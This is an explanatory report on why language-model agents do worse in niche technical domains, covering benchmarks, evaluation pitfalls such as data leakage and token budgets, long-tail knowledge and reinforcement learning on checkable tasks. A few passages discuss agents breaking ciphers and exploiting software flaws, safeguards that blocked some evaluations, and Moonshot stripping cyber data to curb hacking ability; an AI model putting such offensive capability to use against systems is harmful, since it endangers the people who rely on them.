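# Why language-model agents do worse in niche technical domains

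## What makes a technical domain niche, and how agents are tested in one

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. These agents are good at mainstream programming but have often done worse in niche domains, which are technical fields that few people practise and little public text covers. Advanced cryptography has been the usual example.

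Models can do far worse in a niche domain than in a common one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) gave leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved much more than 11% in any of five obscure languages. Results in cryptography looked less extreme but were still poor. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 generation of models on capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden string. The best model solved 56%, while human experts averaged 81%.

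Some of this is already out of date. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested agents that could edit files and run code on the same 80 problems. GPT-5.4, which had failed almost everything in March, solved 99.7% across four of the five languages. In July, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reported that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of 49 real cryptographic designs with known practical attacks, and that some also found previously unpublished flaws. Other specialised work remains harder for agents. Agents' Last Exam is a set of long professional tasks that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected from practitioners. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best agent fully completed 45.9% of them. The remaining question is where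 agents still do worse and what causes the drop there.

### How an agent works

Wang and colleagues used a simple version of the loop. The opening instructions describe the task, the software on the machine and the actions the model may take. In each round the surrounding program extracts one action from the model's reply, runs it and returns the output, for at most 100 rounds.

One of their puzzles shows what the loop adds. The same message *m* has been encrypted twice with RSA, a standard public-key cipher, using one modulus *n* but two exponents. The attacker has both results, *c*₁ = *m*⁷¹ mod *n* and *c*₂ = *m*¹⁰¹ mod *n*. Because 71 and 101 share no factor, they can be combined to give 1, as in 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1. Hence *c*₁³⁷ · *c*₂⁻²⁶ = *m* mod *n*, and the attacker can recover the message without finding the key. A model can know this trick from textbooks and still fail, because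 the numbers are about 300 digits long and language models are unreliable at long arithmetic. In the run that Wang and colleagues print, OpenAI's o3 recognised the weakness, wrote a script to do the calculation and read the answer from its output.

The harness is the program around the model, including its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam under one harness and 20.5% under another, though Sun and colleagues estimate that among well-engineered systems the choice of model still mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. The gap was wider in Whitespace, an obscure programming language whose only meaningful characters are spaces, tabs and line breaks. GPT-5.4 solved nothing in March, even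 with five rounds of error messages, but solved everything when it had a persistent workspace and unlimited local runs.

### What the model has met in training

In pre-training, a language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. In later reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The model's training distribution is the range of material and tasks it was trained on, weighted by how often each appeared.

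In *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Alex Gu, lead author of a 2025 MIT study, gave Brodsky the standard account of why this matters. Rare languages and specialised libraries make up little of the training data, so a model working with them has to extrapolate, which is harder than producing something close to what it has seen.

A field can be missing from the training distribution because little has been written about it, or because there is plenty of text but no exercises. Exercises cost money to build, and reinforcement learning also needs a way to score attempts. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because nobody has a commercial reason to build exercises in them.

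Developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders estimate its contents from proxies. Sharma and Chopra counted public GitHub repositories by topic label and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck (a language with eight one-character commands) and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs take the form of a play. These counts indicate how much text a model could have been trained on, but not how often developers repeated that text or what private data they added.

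### Four things that "specialised" runs together

People call a field specialised for at least four reasons. It may be rare in public text, which repository counts roughly measure. It may be hard, meaning that people trained in it need a long time or often fail. The work may depend on private or unwritten knowledge, so that a capable newcomer with a good library and an internet connection would still be stuck. Or it may lack an automatic check, a test a computer can run to decide whether a result is correct.

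Four examples come out quite differently.

| Example | Rare in public text | Hard for trained people | Private or unwritten knowledge | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web application | No | Usually not | Little, beyond what the client wants | For behaviour, yes; for suitability, no |
| Short program in an obscure language | Extremely | Easy idea, laborious to write | None | Yes |
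| Attacking a cipher | Moderately; the material is in research papers | Extremely | Little | Yes if the attack can run; otherwise no |
| Workflow in proprietary engineering software | Often | Varies; may be routine for an insider | Often a lot | Only if an expert builds one |

Tests in obscure programming languages separate rarity from other sources of difficulty almost completely. The easiest problems only require adding two integers or repeating a line of input, the prompt includes the language's documentation, and a program passes if its output matches the expected output on six tests. But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so a programmer who had read a thousand Brainfuck programs would still find the next one tedious to write.

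Attacking a cipher is nearly the reverse. It is hard, and SIKE, one of the designs in Fluri and colleagues' collection, reached the fourth round of a public US standards competition before anyone broke it. But the specifications and source code are public, and a practical attack is unusually easy to check, because a program can generate fresh secret keys and test the attack on them. Some attacks only have to tell two cases apart, so guessing would succeed half the time. For these, Fluri and colleagues require 17 successes in 20 tries, which guessing would achieve about one time in a thousand.

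The check doesn't work for every attack in the same field. The best known attack on a version of the AES cipher cut from ten rounds to seven needs about 2⁹⁹ steps, which is too many for any computer to run, so someone has to read the argument and judge it.

In proprietary engineering work, the obstacle is more often access. Agents' Last Exam includes simulations of molten plastic filling a mould in Moldex3D, a commercial package, and modelling in Siemens NX. Sharma and colleagues mention more everyday examples, such as companies' internal languages, configuration files and tool conventions, which appear in no public text. An engineer at the firm may find such work easy.

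These tasks also show that a check can be missing because building it takes expert work. Sun and colleagues' grader for cutting-machine instructions first tests whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the instructions score zero; otherwise, the grader measures how accurate the surface is. An expert had to supply a reference result and sensible tolerances before the grader could work.

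### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with its inputs and a rule for success. The tester picks a harness and sets a budget, which limits the time, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or money the agent may use on a task. A grader then judges the result. The score depends on how strict the grading is. On Agents' Last Exam, one agent fully completed 45.9% of the tasks but scored 77.4% when partial credit counted.

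Agents vary from run to run, so testers usually allow several attempts. The common measure is pass@*k*, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of *k* independent attempts. An agent that solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of at least one success. If *p* is 30%, that chance is about 66% for three attempts. The chance that all three succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^3, is under 3%.

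Which of these numbers is relevant depends on whether answers can be checked automatically. Someone attacking a cipher can try three scripts and keep the one that works, so pass@3 describes a real ability. An engineer with three conflicting simulation reports and no way to test them gains much less from the extra attempts.

Human baselines also need careful interpretation. The 81% for experts in *AICrypto* comes from 100 of the 150 challenges, while the models worked on all 150 and had three attempts at each. The gap between experts and models in 2025 was wide enough to be meaningful despite these differences, but a gap of five points would not be.

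### How a score can mislead

A model's training data may contain the answers to a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a widely used test of fixing bugs in public Python projects. All three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human fix or the exact task wording for some problems. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. Such leakage inflates scores most in domains with the most public material, so it exaggerates the gap in scores between common and niche work.

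The same audit found an error in the other direction. Of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved reliably, 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Leakage can affect niche tests too. Every design in the easier part of *CryptanalysisBench* has a published attack, and Fluri and colleagues could not always tell whether a model had derived its attack or remembered it.

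Tests often allow agents too few tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If niche tasks tend to be longer, the cap alone will lower agents' scores in niche domains. Fluri and colleagues saw something similar in their failed runs, where the model had usually found the right weakness but run out of time turning it into working code.

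*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends plotting success against computation instead of reporting a single number. The test machine can also affect scores. Anthropic found a difference of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between its best- and worst-resourced set-ups.

Larger budgets do not always help, however. AISI saw no further gain on a health benchmark, where agents can do little to check their own work. When Sharma and colleagues gave agents more chances to run code in the obscure languages, the stronger agents improved, but the weakest still scored close to the minimum. In Agents' Last Exam, only 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour limit, so time alone cannot explain the low scores.

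Safety refusals are a problem mainly in security and cryptography. Developers train models to decline some requests that look like attacks and also add filters, and testers disagree about how to count refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts as failures in its main score for one set of hacking challenges. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused attempts and excludes the refusals, though there were only 6 in 648 runs, too few to change much.

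Refusals can also remove a model from the comparison. Safeguards blocked Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI could switch off the production safeguards on its own GPT-6 Astra, and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Outside researchers' results on cryptography may therefore lag behind what the newest models can do, a problem that wouldn't affect results on web development.

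The last problem is that tasks differ in length as well as subject. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, in the same harness, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench and 23.3% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that needs only a command line. By their classification, Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes to hours and Agents' Last Exam tasks take hours to weeks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 59-point gap comes from specialisation and how much from length. Setting the same problem in two languages is much better, but the solutions can still differ in length. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the program that finally passed one Brainfuck problem was 24,500 characters long.

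### Four explanations and what each predicts

1. Thin training data: the model has met too little text about the field, which predicts that the drop follows rarity even among tasks of equal difficulty and length, and shrinks when the model gets the missing text.
2. Missing training signal: developers have not run reinforcement learning on the field's tasks, often because no program can score them, which predicts that scores rise soon after somebody builds checkable exercises, however rare the field is.
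3. Unwritten knowledge: the work depends on facts and habits that practitioners keep private or never record, which predicts failures that go away when an insider supplies the missing piece and that public documents or a larger budget do not fix.
4. Greater difficulty and length: specialised tasks are simply harder and longer, which predicts that trained people also struggle with them and that agents do just as badly on equally demanding mainstream work.

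All four of these may apply to a proprietary engineering workflow, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure there. The obscure language and the cipher are more useful evidence because the language is extreme mainly in rarity and the cipher mainly in difficulty.

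## First explanation: the training data are thin

If thin training data cause the drop, a model's accuracy on a subject should rise with the amount of text about that subject in its training data, and removing that text should lower the accuracy. Outsiders can check this directly for some older open models, whose makers published the training text. The clearest results are about facts, which are easier to count than skills.

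### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took two standard sets of factual questions and estimated how many training documents could have taught a model each answer. "Long-tail" knowledge means the many facts that each appear in only a few documents.

One example question is "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Searching for a fixed sentence would miss most ways of stating the answer, so the researchers used entity-linking software, which finds mentions of people, places and things and gives each entity a standard identifier. They first ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and recorded which documents mentioned which entities. They then ran it on the questions and answers to pick out one pair of entities for each question,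 such as Dante and Florence. They counted the documents that mentioned both entities and called these the relevant documents.

Counting the documents that mention both entities in a question is a rough measure, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Of 300 relevant documents checked by hand, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful. But simpler counts did worse. When a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy at all.

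The models were GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two open families from 2021 and 2022, and they answered from memory after seeing four sample questions with answers. The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It correctly answered about 25% of questions that had 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, it was also more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

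### Removing the documents and retraining

This correlation could arise because rare facts are harder for some other reason. To test for this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model from scratch on the rest.

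The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, and deleting those documents made little difference. Since the second model had no relevant documents for any of these questions, the drop in performance in each group indicates roughly how much that group's documents had helped the first model.

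The second model had less text to train on, so it also trained for 30% fewer steps, which could account for some of its decline. A comparison on questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much, but the published comparison covers only questions whose documents were removed. Still, the shorter training made the model only slightly worse overall, so it is unlikely to explain a large decline on the best-documented facts.

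### Bigger models, more text, or a lookup

Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost exactly with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Both figures are far larger than the size of Kimi K3, a very large open model of 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, puts at nearly 3 trillion parameters, or 3 × 10¹². The extrapolation also assumes that the training text and methods stay as they were for BLOOM, so it is better evidence of how little size alone helped than of what later models can do.

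Adding more text of the same kind seemed unlikely to help much. Different teams had collected the major training sets independently, but facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others. The rank correlations between the sets' document counts for each fact ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order.

Giving the model a text to read helped far more. When Kandpal and colleagues added the right 300-word Wikipedia passage to the question, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose steeply, especially on rare facts, and the pattern reversed, with the models now doing best on the rarest questions. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped most on rare facts, though it was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for them. Today's agents can run such searches themselves, so a model's score from memory is now a weaker guide to what the whole system can do.

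These results are several years old, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the research since in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and concluded that larger models have improved mainly on common facts, and that accuracy still falls as facts get rarer. In MIMIC-RD, a medical study they cite, open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. They also report that models that did well on bar-exam questions often invented material when asked about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts.

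The survey adds no measurements of its own. It still relies heavily on Kandpal and colleagues for the relation between document counts and accuracy, so the size of the effect in late-2026 models is uncertain. Badhe and colleagues also complain that researchers have no stable definition of rare knowledge. A fact that hardly appears on the general web may be elementary in materials science, and researchers cannot distinguish it from an unimportant fact by counting how often it appears in web text.

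### Why rare skills might be learned last

A subject that rarely appears in the pre-training data causes few adjustments to the model, and Badhe and colleagues explain that adjustments for more common material can overwrite them. A generic guess may also keep the prediction error low. For example, a model can do fairly well by predicting that someone in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, without learning anything about that person.

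Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into mathematics. They suppose that a model's ability consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A skill here can be small, such as recalling one fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They rank the skills by how often a piece of training text calls for them, and assume that the frequencies follow a power law:

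*p*ₖ ∝ 1/*k*^(α+1)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of training examples that use skill number *k*, and the positive number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. In one version of the model, a language model learns a skill if its training set contains at least τ examples of it. A training set of *D* examples contains *D* × *p*ₖ examples of skill *k*, so the language model learns every skill for which this product is at least τ. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

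To see what this means for a niche subject, suppose α is 1, so a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank. Skill 1 then appears in about 61% of examples, skill 2 in 15%, skill 10 in 0.6%, and skill 500 in about one in 411,000. Suppose also that the model needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Rarest of these comes up once in about | Examples of skill 500 | Share of examples that need a missing skill |
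|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 77 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 246 | 100,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 779 | 1 million | 243 | 0.08% |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the number of skills the model learns by the square root of 10, or about 3.2, and the new skills are ten times rarer than those added by the previous increase. The smallest training set already covers more than 99% of what ordinary text requires, so a model trained on it would look excellent on average but fail completely at skill 500. It would learn that skill rather suddenly, at about 41 million examples.

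Real language probably has a much longer tail than this example. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.083, based on how prediction error fell with model size in Pythia, a family of open models. At that value, a model trained on ten times more data would learn about 8.4 times as many skills. The rarest skill it could learn would still be ten times rarer than before, because its frequency depends only on τ and *D*.

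One test of this idea used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether three particular digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks differed in which three digits counted, so they were equally hard, but some appeared far more often than others in training. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had an approximate threshold of training data, below which a network failed and above which it succeeded.

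The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions from a small Pythia model by the skill they seemed to use, and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. They measured an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, against an expected 1.08. Most individual predictions also improved gradually as models grew. This could mean that each prediction draws on several skills, but they acknowledge that learning may instead be smooth.

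A second version of the quantization model assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as many training steps to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that this holds only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which the number of skills learned grows in direct proportion to the number of training steps. This model's exponents seem closer to published measurements, although the paper does not present it as a full account. If the Domino model is roughly right, rare skills are learned sooner than the quantization model implies.

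The assumption that skills are independent is the most doubtful one for niche domains. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that skills may build on one another. For example, attacking a cipher requires algebra and programming, which are both plentiful in training text, and a model that has learned both may need relatively little cryptographic text to combine them.

### Rare procedures

Frequency in the training data can affect how well a model carries out procedures as well as how well it recalls facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The method is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

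In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a message whose letters had been shifted by 13 places as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent and has the right number of words but is wrong. Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

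McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of English sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but 23% into a rare version. The probability of the answer also mattered, separately from how common the task was. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% if it was an improbable one. Niche work may suffer from both effects, since its methods are uncommon and its correct answers can be unlike ordinary text.

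GPT-4 was a 2023 model working without tools, and later methods reduced the problem. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which covered all 25 possible shifts, models decoded significantly better when the prompt had them write out the steps. The group that ran the original experiments then tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same way.

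An agent that can run code can avoid this problem by writing a script. A few lines of Python will decode any shift, and switching from 13 to 12 means changing one number. Rarity would then matter only if it kept the agent from recognising the cipher. This approach depends on the procedure being easy to express in a common programming language, which is true of letter shifts but not of everything specialists do.

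### Separating rarity from difficulty

Rare subjects are often difficult, so a low score in a niche field does not by itself show that thin data are to blame. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their results on factual questions by measuring how well people did. Five people had answered each question, and the researchers scored one person's answer by whether it agreed with the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

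The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people had the background text in front of them while the models answered from memory. Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects also tend to be shorter and easier to search. Better evidence is that GPT-Neo, when given the right passage, also did best on the rarest questions. Those questions were not hard to answer from a text. The models had trouble because they had to recall facts that their training data hardly mentioned.

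The artificial subtasks and the shift ciphers support the same point for procedures, because they vary frequency while keeping difficulty almost constant. The ciphers differ slightly in difficulty because shifting a letter 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a model decoding that cipher cannot make an error by shifting in the wrong direction.

Rarity in the training data can lower accuracy by itself, at least when a model works without tools. It is much harder to say how much rarity contributes in a real specialised field. A field with little public text usually lacks exercises too, so a document count reflects several causes.

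### Taking a subject out of training

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot provided an unusual test of this explanation. It was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would let anyone download and run the model, and wanted to limit misuse by hackers. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills.

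Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual defences switched on. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81%. Constantin reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of both, had scored 33.3%.

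The full version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of them, or 83%, without the security material that Moonshot had removed. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, which counts against a strong form of the thin-data explanation, in which ability in a field comes mainly from material about that field. General skill at long coding tasks is the obvious candidate, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of domains. Kimi K3's low starting score probably reflected a real weakness, too. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a joint UK-US study gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

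The missing material still lowered the model's performance, by more than the headline scores suggest. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt.

Moonshot's figures measure how much extra security material helps a model that had probably been trained on a good deal of it already, so they cannot show how a model would do without any. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro is "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it began with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. Maier says the deleted text came from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, deleted their documents before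 training began.

Moonshot removed the text and the practice tasks together, so the results also cannot separate the effect of thin data from that of missing training signal. Either could account for most of the 9.5 points. The launch post gives no details of the training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much the filters caught. Software security is also a favourable case for transfer, because finding a flaw in the Linux kernel mostly involves reading and debugging code. A model without training material on a proprietary moulding simulator would have much less related experience to draw on.

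## Second explanation: developers have not trained for the domain, or its results are hard to check

Moonshot withheld both text and practice tasks, and the second explanation is that the practice matters more than the text. On this view, models are good at mathematics and programming mainly because developers used reinforcement learning in those fields. Developers chose them because a computer can check the answers.

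### The argument from verifiability

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that "the new most predictive feature to look at is verifiability". He argued that it matters how far an AI can practise a task, which requires the task to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt.

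According to the longer text on MarketNews, checkable tasks should improve quickly, possibly beyond the level of top experts, while creative work, strategic work and tasks that depend on real-world context should lag. For these slower tasks, developers must hope that skill carries over from elsewhere, or fall back on having the model imitate people. A month later, in a passage Willison also quotes, Karpathy described reinforcement learning against automatic checks as the major new training stage of 2025. Models trained this way had begun breaking problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

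Checkability can't be the full explanation, because a computer can check a Brainfuck program as easily as a Python one. In a later summary on MarketNews, Karpathy added a second factor, "training attention", which the obscure languages did not get.

Developers have trained models heavily for programming. Haldar points out in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that the people who build models are programmers, so they use their own coding agents all day and run into the failures. They also get feedback at once, whereas the quality of legal advice may only become clear when a case ends years later. Legal advice therefore fails Karpathy's efficiency criterion, even if the verdict is clear. But Haldar also stresses how much programmers have written in public. Since programming has both plentiful public text and results that are quick to check, its success is poor evidence for one explanation over the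 other.

Sun and colleagues argue that once a field has a checkable and widely used benchmark, "progress in that domain tends to accelerate", as it did in computer vision after ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They mapped 16 major benchmarks onto their own list of 55 professional fields and found that 13 fields had no coverage. The history suggests that benchmarks speed up progress, but researchers may also prefer to build them where they already expect progress, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway.

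### Attempts, scores and updates

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps.

1. Attempts: the model receives a task and writes several complete answers. It chooses each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Score: a program gives an answer 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the program compares the final result with a known one, and in programming it runs tests.
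3. Update: the training procedure works out how much better or worse each attempt scored than expected, a quantity called the advantage. It then makes the tokens in better-than-expected attempts more probable and the others less so. Common methods limit how far one update can move any probability.

The procedure then moves on to other tasks. Yue and colleagues examined one open coding model that was trained on about 12,000 programming problems over 832 steps.

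Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method is easy to scale once someone has supplied the tasks, the check and an environment. For an agent, the environment is usually a virtual machine that has the right files and software and resets after every run. The model also has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt scores 0, the procedure has no better attempts to reinforce.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the training procedure compares each score with the average of the 16. The model learns from a task only if the attempts include both a success and a failure.

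| Chance of success per attempt | Average successes in 16 attempts | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.0016 | 0.16% |

When one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one group in 625 provides any signal. At 2 million tokens per attempt, which is plausible for an hour of skilled work, training uses about 20 billion tokens per success. The model learns little even from a success, because the run may contain hundreds of actions and a single score of 1 makes all of them more probable, including mistakes that didn't affect the result.

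Calculus gives the same result. If one parameter θ sets the log-odds of success, the expected score is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope, *p*(1 − *p*), determines how strongly the training procedure pushes θ. The slope is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. It also approaches zero as *p* approaches 1, so tasks the model always solves are equally useless for training.

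Developers can work around this by giving partial credit, starting with easier versions of a task, or first training the model on worked solutions. But in a niche domain, each method requires someone who knows the field well enough to judge what counts as partial progress.

### Whether this training adds ability

The first successes come mostly from pre-training. Yue and colleagues go further and argue that current reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. To test this, they compared models before and after this training, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

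The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

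Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every benchmark they tried, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it had solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

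Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks. It beat its base model whether the two were given few attempts or many, including on some tasks where the base model failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had limited their claim to current methods, and suggested that longer training and many-step interaction with an environment might do better. The models Yue and colleagues tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and answered in a single step, so their results are weak evidence about late-2026 agents, which act in many steps.

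The distinction between finding and adding ability is also less clear in long tasks. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises that rate to 95% per step, the agent will finish 36% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even if training only made the agent more reliable at steps it could already do.

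In niche domains, exercises should work much better once pre-training or a teacher has brought the model to the point of succeeding occasionally, because a model that almost never succeeds has few successes to learn from. The strong version of Yue and colleagues' claim would mean that exercises cannot make up for missing text, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could introduce reasoning that the base model lacked. This helps the weaker models in a field but not the best one, which has no stronger model to copy.

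### What it takes to build the exercises

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training environments or on experts in narrow fields. The labour that goes into public benchmarks gives some idea of the cost, since a training exercise needs the same parts.

Agents' Last Exam drew on more than 250 industry experts. Outside contributors submitted 960 of its 1,490 task instances, and the organisers commissioned the other 530. Experts uploaded past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers then turned each accepted project into a working environment with a grader, and a committee of experts checked the reference answer and the tolerances. The committee had not yet finished reviewing 323 instances when Sun and colleagues published.

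Making a task checkable can also change what it tests. In their guidelines, Sun and colleagues reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters", because no program can judge whether a game is well designed. They accept a task to reproduce a specific existing game, because a program can compare its maps and characters' attributes with those of the original. An agent trained only on reproduction tasks would get no practice at deciding what makes a game good.

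Commercial suppliers now produce such tasks too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in November 2026, of 206 tasks in 11 domains, made with 14 specialised data companies. About 19 tasks per domain is enough for a rough test, but tiny compared with the 12,000 problems used to train one small coding model. Kan and colleagues picked domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, materials science and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate, reasoning that many tasks already don't justify the price of the best models. If developers choose training tasks in the same way, niches with rich customers will get them long before niches whose results are just as easy to check but whose customers have less money.

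### Whether checkable niches advance faster

Recent results broadly fit this explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. Attacks on ciphers, a niche whose results can also be checked, improved quickly in 2026. Results on ordinary professional work look worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index.

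These comparisons don't settle much because too many things vary at once. Office work differs from mathematics in how much background it assumes as well as in how easy it is to check. Some results also fit this explanation poorly. Every task in Agents' Last Exam has an automatic check, yet in the original results the average agent fully completed under 1% of the hardest tier. Developers may not have trained on anything similar, or the tasks may just have been very long. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering, even though that is among the easiest professional work to check.

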